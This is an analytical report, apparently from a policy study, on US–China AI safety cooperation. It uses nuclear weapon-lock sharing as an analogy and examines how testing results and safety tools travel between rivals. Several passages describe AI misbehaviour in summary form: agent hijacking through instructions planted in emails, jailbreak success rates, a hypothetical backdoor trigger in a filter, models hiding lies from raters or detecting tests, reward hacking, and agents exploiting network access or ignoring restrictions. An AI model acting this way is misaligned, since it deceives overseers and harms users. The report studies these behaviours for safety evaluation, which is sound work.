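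The two presidents met in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and were conspicuously friendly, so the talks can evidently survive some friction. But AI was competing for attention with both harder and easier subjects. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen pointed out that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI, and that both sides might choose something easy first. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, so it could end if the two countries' trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027, collapses. Thorbecke argues for keeping the AI dialogue separate from the trade negotiations, so that neither side can trade a safety promise for a tariff cut or access to chips.

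UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI session for the 27th, which from context means 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day or agreed on anything. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

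Before the Shenzhen summit, the experts who spoke to VOA would have counted the next round of talks a success even if the two sides did no more than exchange information about recent incidents, their safety practices and their views of the risks. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship could support.

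So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and to set up an incident channel, and the American side expects test methods to be shared. None of the public accounts describes a safety practice that a developer in either country has adopted because of the talks. The new dialogue is only a few months old, so the lack of examples is better evidence of its pace than of what it could eventually do.

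### Research agendas and joint tests

Some projects combine diplomacy with publication. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference in April 2025 that drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They agreed on a list of research problems and published it the following month for anyone to use. The list covers ways to assess a system's risks, build systems that behave as intended, and keep control of them once they are in use.

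Individual Chinese researchers took part, but the Chinese government did not. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, were on the conference's planning committee with Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Employees of leading American AI companies also attended.

The participants also compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. They thought risk tests and safety standards were promising subjects for cooperation because sharing them gives away little commercial advantage.

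A research agenda is useful when researchers in Beijing and Boston are deciding what to work on. If both choose problems from the same list and publish their results, each can build on the other's work without further negotiation. But an agenda cannot make a model safer by itself. The engineer with the lying chatbot would learn from it that detecting deception is an important problem, which the engineer already knows.

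Joint testing can pass on more know-how. National AI institutes choose a model, agree on the tasks and scoring rules, run the tests separately and compare results. If one team finds that the model refuses a dangerous request and another finds that it complies, they have to work out why. Perhaps the translation changed the request, one team gave the model more time, or the judges disagreed about what counts as a refusal. The teams learn a lot about testing by resolving these differences, and they can publish the corrected method.

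The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has organised several exercises like this. In the second, its members tested two open models in ten languages, including Mandarin. China was not one of the network's ten founding members, and the United States did not invite it when hosting the first meeting in San Francisco, a few months after the Geneva talks. So the network did some of the work of adapting safety tests to Chinese without an official Chinese institute. A Chinese laboratory can read the published results, but Chinese officials had no say in which requests counted as harmful.

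CAISI, the American government institute that tests advanced AI, evaluates Chinese models on its own. Geopolitechs mentions a test of DeepSeek V4 that put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The United States learns something about China's capabilities from such tests, but the developer doesn't gain a colleague to ask about the results.

Some Chinese experts hesitate about joint tests because they fear the tests would let the United States collect intelligence on Chinese companies. They are most worried about white-box testing, in which the tester can examine a model's weights, code or training data. Black-box testing, in which the tester only sends messages to the model and reads its answers, exposes less. But it also makes it harder to check whether the model is safe and whether the developer has supplied the model it actually uses.

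The fear of espionage should be weakest for a model whose weights are already public. An American and a Chinese institute could each download the same open model, run the same tests on their own computers and meet to compare the scores. Neither would have to give the other access to an unreleased system. They would still reveal something about how they test, and a good result would prove nothing about the models that either country keeps private. But comparing scores would give their testers a real disagreement to work through together, which an exchange of best practices might not.

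## What publication could and could not transfer: the case of nuclear weapon locks

The AI talks between the United States and China are too new to show which safety practices spread through publication and which need personal contact. The record on nuclear weapons is longer. Since the early 1960s, the United States has shared some of its safeguards with rival nuclear powers through public speeches, scientific conferences and visits between weapons laboratories. It has also sometimes refused to share them.

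*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four cases: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. It attributes the mixed record to how complicated the safeguard was and how well the two sides got along.

### Seatbelts and automatic braking

Ding contrasts seatbelts with automatic braking. A seatbelt is a strap fixed to the car's frame. A carmaker that has only read a description of one can probably work out how to make it, and it will fit almost any car. Automatic braking has to combine sensors, software and brakes in a particular model. Engineers must tune it to stop for a child but not for a plastic bag, and test it on wet roads and with dirty sensors. A competitor who reads that automatic braking exists learns what to aim for but very little about how to build it.

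In Ding's theory, a state can pass on a simple safeguard as a concept, and the recipient's engineers can fill in the details without meeting the sender. A complex safeguard is built into the whole system, and making it work takes tacit knowledge. Engineers from rival weapons programmes can pass on this knowledge only if they and their governments trust each other to some degree, and building that trust takes repeated contact.

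China's weapons programme shows how hard it is to put everything in writing, even for one's own successors. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) reports that China sees the loss of tacit knowledge between generations as its greatest long-term weakness now that it no longer tests its weapons. Its main weapons laboratory therefore runs a graduate school, where leaders of the programme supervise the students. It had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Hecker directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of the cooperation he describes.

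PALs have moved along Ding's scale. The first ones were close to combination locks, which technicians could add to existing weapons. Designers put later versions deep inside the warhead, where a thief cannot easily bypass them, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. An official could explain the early locks in a speech, but to copy the later ones, a recipient would have to understand how the lock interacts with the rest of the warhead. An American who taught that properly would reveal a lot about American warheads.

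One-point safety is even harder to separate from the weapon. A warhead has it if an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Nobody can add it afterwards like a lock, because it depends on the design of the warhead's explosive and nuclear material. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked it and that China relied on careful handling instead. Chinese scientists told them that China needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before a test ban came into force. Foreign advice might have shortened that work but could hardly have replaced it.

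### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

The United States had little experience with PALs when it began telling the Soviet Union about them. In June 1962, *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) set out a crash programme to fit the locks to American nuclear weapons in Europe. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had given Kennedy a list of options only two weeks earlier.

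Articles in the press discussed the idea, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, spoke about it in public. Soviet officials could read all this without asking anyone. Scientists from both sides also met in person at a conference of Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures who work informally to reduce the risk of war, and there was a further meeting in Chicago.

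The Soviet case combined publication with something close to Track II, and the two probably helped each other. An American scientist could discuss a lock without giving away a secret because a Pentagon official had already described it, and a Soviet scientist could ask whether Washington meant what it had published. But because the Americans used both channels, nobody can tell whether the articles and the speech alone would have been enough.

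Ding counts the case as a success for sharing a simple concept. But his evidence that the Soviet Union acted on the American hints is indirect, and Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to want tight control. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they relied on procedures to keep that control. Soviet troops in Cuba stored the nuclear warheads apart from the missiles. The defence minister had declined to sign an order that would have given the local commander some authority to use nuclear weapons, and he cabled twice during the crisis to forbid any use without Moscow's explicit permission.

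These procedures worked. A leadership that cared this much about control would have quickly seen the point of a coded lock, so it is plausible that a hint was enough. It is also plausible that Soviet engineers would have built one without the hint, in which case the American information may only have given the Soviets the locks a few years sooner.

RAND instead attributes the success of American sharing with the Soviet Union to earlier engagement between experts, and the failures with China and Pakistan to its absence. Ding's account does not support this for 1961–63. Pugwash scientists had been meeting since 1957, but American and Soviet weapons engineers had no programme of visits, and their governments had come close to nuclear war two months before McNaughton spoke. RAND's explanation fits Russia after 1994 much better.

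### China, 1990–99

China had asked for help with PALs well before the period that Ding studies. Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who wanted every nuclear state to have the locks, agreed to visit China on condition that he could see its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. During the visit, which Hecker dates to 1982, Agnew's hosts let him walk through the test tunnels and take home rock samples, and they gave him a request for PAL technology to carry back to Washington.

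The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. That argument looks weak, because the treaty is mainly meant to stop weapons from spreading to states that lack them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Ding's account of the 1990s also includes a PAL request that the United States turned down.

Ding counts nine visits during the decade, some of which gave the visitors extraordinary access. In June 1990, five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites, although their hosts knew that only two of them were weapons scientists. The other three worked in intelligence analysis. In October 1994, Hecker took four colleagues to the weapons laboratory's headquarters in Mianyang, where the Chinese listed eight possible subjects for joint work, from shock-wave physics to safeguards for nuclear materials.

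Hecker's plan was close to the approach that Ding's theory implies. He wanted to start with basic science, because it is the easiest subject on which to build trust. From there he wanted to work up to weapon safety, in which his hosts had shown particular interest, but the Americans and Chinese never got that far.

Ding argues that the two sides had too little trust and contact to transfer such a complex safeguard. They also misunderstood each other's terms, an easy mistake because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The word covers both a lock that stops a thief from using a weapon and a design that stops the weapon from exploding in a fire. It also appears in the Chinese term for "AI safety", so the confusion could easily return in today's talks.

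Hecker puts more of the blame on Washington. The State Department confined the initial cooperation to nonproliferation and safeguards for nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised it, and most of them worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Under these rules, Los Alamos could not pursue the scientific subjects the Chinese had proposed, and it lost the close ties to weapons scientists that the visits had created.

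The narrower programme still led to workshops from 1996 and joint projects from 1997. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) identifies the first substantial project as a demonstration of how to protect and track nuclear materials. It took place over a week in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing, and let Chinese officials see the separate technologies working as one system.

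In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. According to Brandt and Hecker, the committee also alleged that China had used the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence. After the report, the Chinese weapons laboratories broke off contact.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified warhead information, and thought this had probably sped up China's weapons development. But the panel had not yet found signs of the information in China's deployed weapons. It urged the government to assess the value of the scientific contacts, including for weapons safety and control, before abandoning them. Hecker says Congress and the government ignored this advice.

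Several people tried to revive the programme in the following decade. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's nuclear weapons programme, asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, favoured resuming the programme and could get other officials to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration ever stated both points in writing, and the programme between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

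### Where contact with China did work

Some of the best support for Ding's theory comes from civilian nuclear cooperation, which is not among his four cases. From 1984, American laboratories taught Chinese specialists how to measure and account for nuclear materials. Some of the teaching was in courses and lectures, but by July 1994 five Chinese scientists had also completed extended stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, another American laboratory. According to Hecker, the five became the foundation of China's safeguards system and set up accounting programmes at its first two nuclear power plants.

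In 1981, a Chinese vice premier asked Louis Rosen, a Los Alamos physicist, how China could catch up in science. Rosen told him to send hundreds of the best young people abroad each year, for at least a year at a time. A scientist who spends a year in a laboratory sees how colleagues respond when a measurement comes out wrong, which a visiting delegation may never see.

In Hecker's view, China was always more interested in how Americans worked than in particular facts about American weapons. Good research methods stay useful long after such facts go out of date. Contact that teaches working methods can spread safety practice well, but it can also help the recipient with much else.

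Civilian cooperation continued after the Cox report. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the physical protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and the two countries later set up the nuclear security centre where the experts convened by NTI met in July 2026. Hecker believes that China's military sites also benefited, because the weapons laboratory could learn from the civilian institute. But he concedes that Americans lost the direct contact that would have let them check. He also spent decades promoting the cooperation, so he may be inclined to think well of its results.

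Researchers at Stanford University later found a way to discuss technical matters with Chinese counterparts without handing over designs. In workshops between 2014 and 2020, the two groups worked through imagined attacks with radioactive material and asked what a defence would have to do. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could by then build whatever equipment it considered essential, so it was more useful to discuss the threat and the requirements. Young professionals took part in tabletop exercises, where they had to make decisions as a scenario developed. Such exercises can convey some judgement about what to worry about, while leaving each side to design its own safeguards.

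### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists or rogue officers might get hold of one. A permissive action link (PAL) would have been an obvious remedy, but according to Ding, the Pakistanis feared that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons.

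The fear was reasonable. A PAL exists to stop a weapon from working, so it would be a good place to hide a second way of doing so. Pakistani engineers could have ruled this out only by understanding the lock about as well as its designers did, which would have required the Americans to explain technology they considered secret.

The United States provided about $100 million of simpler aid instead. Sanger and Broad reported that it included night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. A guard can use goggles without knowing anything about warheads, and the goggles give the Americans no access to the weapon, so this example fits Ding's theory well. The goggles could help keep intruders out of a storage site, but they would not stop an insider who was already next to the weapon.

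Government lawyers also objected to sharing PALs. The treaty argument was stronger with Pakistan than it had been with China, because the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. RAND adds that American policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

Publication avoids the kill-switch problem, because a state that builds its own lock from a published concept knows what is in it. The general idea of PALs had been public for nearly forty years by then. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks of their own, but outsiders cannot check how good the locks are or whether every weapon has one.

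### Russia, 1994–2007

American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992. In 1994 their governments agreed on what became known as the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let specialists share technical information about protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

The Americans and Russians had far more in common with each other than either had with the Chinese. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, compared with 45 or 46 for China. Hecker says the Americans worked with the Russians as peers. Experienced engineers can learn a lot from a brief remark because they already know which problems it might solve.

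This made it easier to use what Ding's account calls "negative guidance", in which an expert warns a colleague that an approach will fail but does not say which one works. If a Russian engineer describes a proposed mechanism, an American who is not allowed to discuss the American design can still advise against relying on the Russian one, and so save the engineer months of work. One answer reveals little, though a long series of them might allow the engineer to reconstruct the American design.

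Negative guidance depends on conversation. Someone writing a manual for publication can warn of common mistakes but cannot know which one a particular reader is about to make. The engineer also has to trust the adviser's motives, because a rival could use negative guidance to steer people away from a design that works.

Ding also points to TOBOS, a monitoring system that came out of the cooperation. Monitoring has to suit the objects being watched, the buildings that hold them and the guards' routines, so it belongs towards the complex end of his scale, with automatic braking. TOBOS is therefore better evidence of a complex transfer than another round of visits would have been.

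But Russia after 1991 was an unusual recipient. The Soviet collapse had left nuclear weapons scattered across several new states, nuclear material poorly guarded, and scientists without enough work. The United States was paying for much of the effort to address these problems, so Russian laboratories had a financial reason as well as a pressing practical one to let foreigners in. Hecker went to China in 1994 expecting similar turmoil but did not find it.

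### How much four cases can prove

Ding chose the four cases himself, and each has at least one explanation that competes with his:

| Case | Ding's explanation | A competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The lock was simple enough to share as a concept | Soviet leaders wanted tighter control and would have built locks anyway |
| China, 1990–99 | The two sides had too little trust and contact to share a complex safeguard | Washington would not allow help with warheads |
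| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Mistrust, including fear of a kill switch, ruled out a complex safeguard | American lawyers and policymakers opposed sharing |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Repeated contact built enough trust to share complex safeguards | The Soviet collapse gave both sides an urgent reason to cooperate, and Russia needed money |

The competing explanations weaken Ding's argument most in the cases of China and Pakistan. Ding argues that a complex safeguard is hard to transfer even when the sender wants to share it. But the United States refused to share permissive action links (PALs) with either country, so nobody found out whether the recipients could have made them work. Ding could reply that mistrust caused the refusals, and it probably did in part. If so, the cases show that governments withhold sensitive technology from states they mistrust, and they are much weaker evidence about tacit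 knowledge.

In none of the four cases did a willing sender hand over full instructions for a complex safeguard without the two sides' engineers meeting. Such a case would be a better test. If the recipient failed at first and succeeded later with help from visiting engineers, missing tacit knowledge would be a convincing explanation for the failure.

The theory also does not explain how the first contact comes about, since engineers need some trust to start meeting and have to meet to build trust. A shared emergency started the contact with Russia. Contact with China came about partly by luck. Ray Nix, later a physicist at Los Alamos, and Yang Fujia, who had close ties to China's weapons scientists, had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964, and Yang later arranged many of the visits. This gives some support to RAND's advice that American and Chinese AI experts should get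 to know each other before their governments need them to cooperate.

Even with these weaknesses, the basic distinction seems right. The idea of a coded lock was easy to publish, but as far as the record shows, nobody in the four cases learned to build a complex safeguard from published material alone. The cases do not show how much contact a complex safeguard requires, or whether a capable recipient could build one without contact, given enough time.

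### Two AI safeguards on the same scale

The largest difference with AI is that released code works as delivered, so publication can transfer much more than it could with nuclear weapons. A reader of McNaughton's speech learned that a lock was possible but still had to design, build and test one, while someone who downloads Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, gets a working program.

It also means that "complex" has to refer to how closely a safeguard is integrated with the rest of the system. A content filter may contain billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody understands and still be easy to install. A developer can add OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to a chatbot without retraining the chatbot or explaining to anyone how it works, so a stand-alone filter belongs near the seatbelt end of the scale.

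A filter still takes some judgement to use well. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 percent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will stop 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, more than ten false alarms for each harmful message caught. An engineer who had seen only the two percentages might not expect the resulting complaints. But a paragraph in the manual could explain the problem, and the engineer would in any case discover it within a day.

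Pakistan's worry about the kill switch applies to filters too. An engineer can check a testing program's source code for hidden commands. A filter's weights are much harder to inspect, so its publisher could in principle have trained it to let through any message that contains a secret phrase. A cautious company could use the published method to train its own filter, much as a state can build its own lock.

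Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is much closer to automatic braking, because it changes the model itself. The developer uses people's ratings to train a second model, which predicts how highly they would rate any answer. The chatbot then goes through further training to earn high predicted ratings without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In simplified form, the developer tries to maximise

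*r* − *βd*

where *r* is the predicted rating, *d* measures how far the chatbot has drifted, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. If *β* is too small, the chatbot may learn to exploit errors in the predictions, for example by flattering users. If *β* is too large, it will hardly change. The best value depends on the model and on the people doing the rating, so another laboratory's setting is only a starting point. The developer also has to write instructions for the raters and notice when they reward answers that merely sound careful.

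Alibaba reported using RLHF for its Qwen chatbots as early as 2023, and no government had to arrange laboratory visits first. Ding's theory implies that RLHF would spread poorly without contact between engineers, but several things probably helped it. A developer can repeat a small training run many times and learn from the failures, whereas China has conducted only 45 or 46 nuclear tests. RLHF also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, so companies had a commercial reason to persevere. And AI researchers move between American and Chinese institutions, taking their habits with them, much as Western-trained Chinese scientists did in Hecker's account. Personal contact therefore helped the published method spread here too, without diplomats organising it.

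Trial and error works best for faults a developer can see. An engineer soon notices if RLHF has made a chatbot rude or useless. It is much harder to notice that a chatbot has learned to hide its lies from the raters, because its scores improve just as they would if it had become honest. A laboratory could repeat that mistake through dozens of training runs while following every published instruction correctly. It would benefit most from talking to someone who had been fooled in the same way and could say which reassuring result not to trust.

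## Reciprocity, feedback and knowing whether the practice is used

A state that helps its rival with AI safety can get three kinds of return. Suppose an American company gives a Chinese laboratory a test for deception in AI models. The laboratory might share a test of its own, which is reciprocity. It might report that the American test misses lies told in Chinese, which is feedback. It might also show that it now runs the test on its models before releasing them, which gives the company assurance of use. Any of these can happen without the others, so a laboratory could publish excellent research and never run the American test.

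A sender that mainly wants to prevent accidents abroad needs assurance most, because its help can prevent them only if the rival uses it. Assurance is also the hardest of the three to get.

### What the rival shares in return

Nobody who downloads an open tool has to share anything in return, but Chinese organisations publish a fair amount of safety work anyway. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a July 2025 study in which the Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institution, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk. The lab found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and signs that several would deceive people strategically.

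Some of this work is directly useful to American developers. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in *A Safety Report*. Most of the team works at Fudan University in Shanghai, so two American companies received an unrequested outside test from a rival country. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The team concluded that developers cannot simply patch the problem, because it results from prolonged training towards an imperfect goal.

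None of this proves that open release brings reciprocity. Alibaba presumably had reasons to publish that didn't depend on American companies releasing safety tools. But publications do travel in both directions. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* discusses a report by staff of Chinese ministries, an industry alliance and CAICT, a state think tank. That report cites an international list of common weaknesses in language models and a paper on jailbreaking by researchers at a German institute.

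Talks let a state ask for something specific. An American delegation could offer advice on organising red-team exercises in return for an account of how Chinese regulators test models before registering them. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, called for work on a more ambitious exchange, mutual international recognition of test results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A developer whose model had passed a Chinese test might then not have to repeat an equivalent test abroad. Only governments could agree to that, and each would first have to see enough of the other's tests to judge whether they were equivalent.

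A state's gains from such an exchange depend on what the other side has. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* argues that China still lacks the technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks that the United States is building, and that cooperation is worth only as much as both sides bring to it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. An American institute that shared its testing notes with the association's staff might therefore learn little about testing in return. It would probably do better to share them with the association's members, which include the Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua University.

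### Reports of what failed

Open release is good at collecting reports of small faults. An engineer in Shenzhen can report a bug in a public tool under a pseudonym and suggest a fix without involving a ministry. The publisher is much less likely to hear about failures that involve unreleased models.

The state can further restrict the flow of information. Alex Colville gives an example in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The Chinese company Z.ai kept a public list of software weaknesses its GLM-5.3 model had found in other people's code, and said that all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says that future findings will appear through state databases.

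Chinese rules from 2025 also require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose them publicly either. Most of what is public appears in technical papers, where Chinese developers have admitted that their agents exploited network access that the test environment already allowed and, in some cases, crashed the company's own infrastructure. None has disclosed an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident in someone else's systems.

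In official talks, governments could share some information that the public never sees, because the authorities receive the incident reports. The incident channel the two governments are setting up would help, but warnings alone would give only partial feedback. If China warned that an agent had escaped from its test environment, American companies could protect their networks, but they could correct their own tests only if China also said which tests the agent had passed beforehand.

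Chinese officials might hesitate to add that, since the United States could use the admission to argue against Chinese AI. A tester at an off-the-record expert meeting could admit it with less risk.

### Five levels of assurance

Suppose the American company has published its deception test and wants to know whether the Chinese laboratory uses it. The evidence could reach any of five levels:

| Level | Evidence that reaches it | How the evidence can mislead |
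|---|---|---|
| Available | The laboratory's staff can reach the files from China | They may not know the files exist |
| Downloaded | Download counts, copies on Chinese sites | Automated systems account for many downloads |
| Run | Published scores, or a detailed fault report | The laboratory may have tested only its best-behaved model |
| Acted on | A delayed launch, or a retrained model that lies less | The laboratory may have had another reason |
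| Applied to the strongest internal systems | Test records from inside the laboratory, or an inspector with access | The laboratory may hide its strongest system |

A publisher can establish the first level on its own and usually gets some evidence of the second. Download counts are easy to compare but hard to interpret. CAISI, the American testing institute, used them to measure the popularity of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after its release, the model had less than 5 percent as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same age. These counts give some indication of demand for the two models, but they don't show what anyone did with them, and counts for a safety tool have the same limitation.

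The best public evidence that someone has run a tool is a description of their methods that names it. In May 2026, for example, CAISI reported that it had tested a DeepSeek model using the built-in agent from Inspect, the British testing framework. A Chinese developer could put a similar sentence in a technical paper. A citation is weaker evidence, because the writers may have read about a method without trying it.

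CAICT also tests Chinese models and issues certificates, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* indicates that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports. From those results, a foreign reader can learn that several models were tested and some did badly, but not which developers made them.

Talks can provide more direct evidence at the third and fourth levels. A Chinese tester could show colleagues the records of a test and explain what the company did about a bad score. Evidence at the fifth level is hard to get through either channel, because it is held inside the company and concerns the systems the company most wants to protect.

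### What Chinese developers publish about their tests

Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI figure that five of ten leading Chinese developers have published safety results, which gives a rough idea of how many reach the third level in public. Concordia's report for 2026 came out on 14 July, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The standard is low, since a developer can meet it by publishing results for one model and none for its others.

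SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted releases instead of developers, and the result looks much worse. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results out by launch day.

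These figures are compatible with Concordia's, because Concordia counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts models. If a company reports on one of its 50 models, Concordia counts the company as reporting, while SemiAnalysis's method gives it a rate of 2 percent. The older releases also date from a time when fewer developers anywhere published such results, and the 857 models presumably include many minor variants that nobody would test separately.

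More worryingly for anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published tests for all three of cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The companies may have run such tests privately, and Colville reports that many of them withhold the details of their internal testing. A missing report is therefore only weak evidence that nobody ran the test, but without one a foreign sender cannot tell whether anyone did.

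SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, although the leading ones have published safety reports for some of their major models. But poor practice isn't confined to China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe.

### Testing a rival's models without its consent

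If developers publish their models' weights, a sender does not have to rely on what those developers say about themselves. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign institute can download one and test it on its own computers without asking the developer or the Chinese government. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that this makes open-weight models a promising subject for cooperation, because researchers anywhere can check whether a model meets a standard without trusting its developer.

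The US government published its best-known test of this kind in September 2025. CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. Its main safety findings concerned R1-0528, which it considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models:

- **Agent hijacking** means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that it abandons its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on advanced American models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
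- **Jailbreaking** means wording a request so that a model does what it would normally refuse to do. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

(94 is about 12 times 8, but the two findings come from separate tests.)

The gap is large, but the lack of online filters in the test may explain part of it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. The test would therefore have missed any filters that DeepSeek puts around the model online. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's own papers reported a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of comparable models from other companies, but claimed that a "risk control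 system" had solved the problem. The China Media Project then tried DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running, and easily obtained instructions for making explosives and poisons. Its tests were informal, but they suggest that missing filters do not explain the whole gap.

Newer Chinese models have done better in some respects. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported mixed results for what was then probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that its setup worked.

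CAISI then tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But when the request did not sound malicious, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software weakness. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards or hijacking, so foreigners learned much more about these from CAISI's test than from the developer.

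CAISI also tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. The closed American models ran with their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service. CAISI warns that results could differ on that service. The comparison is fair if the concern is a criminal who downloads the weights, but it may understate how careful Z.ai is with its own customers. A criminal with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing, so even perfect refusals would give limited protection.

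Later that month, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyberattacks. The model's weights were not due out until a few days later, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack software or a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected companies at most.

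Chinese organisations test these models as well. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports on a test of DeepSeek's version 4.1 by Fangcun, a Chinese safety company. Fangcun found that the model improved substantially on earlier DeepSeek models and came close to leading closed models in several areas. It also found cases where the model prioritised finishing its task over following its restrictions. Global Times is a state-run newspaper and Fangcun sells safety services, so neither is a disinterested source. But if an independent tester confirmed the improvement, that would be evidence that DeepSeek had acted to address its models' faults.

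### What outside tests cannot show

A better score alone does not show what caused it. GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking because Z.ai used a published foreign method, because its engineers devised their own, or because a more capable model is less easily confused. A government that only wants safer Chinese models need not care which explanation is right, unless it is deciding whether to publish the next tool, because a tool improves safety only if someone uses it.

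Models can also recognise when they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that both Chinese and American models do this, and that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus did it most often in one comparison, at nearly 80 percent. A foreign institute with the weights can reduce the problem by repeating a test in many forms, but unlike the developer, it does not know which tests the model saw in training.

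More seriously, an outside institute can test only the models it can get. A company may keep its strongest system for internal research or for the military, and outsiders can learn little from its open-weight model about how it handles that system. Chinese officials might not know how the company handles it either. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess models based on their capabilities. A Chinese official could therefore promise in good faith that companies test their models without having seen any results for their internal models.

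China has less access to American models than the United States has to Chinese ones, because the best American models are closed. Chinese researchers can send messages to some of them, as the Fudan team presumably did, but cannot download them. The United States therefore gets more assurance from testing than China does, without giving anything in return. That could change if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, although Concordia AI judged in October 2026 that China's new export controls on AI would not end open releases.

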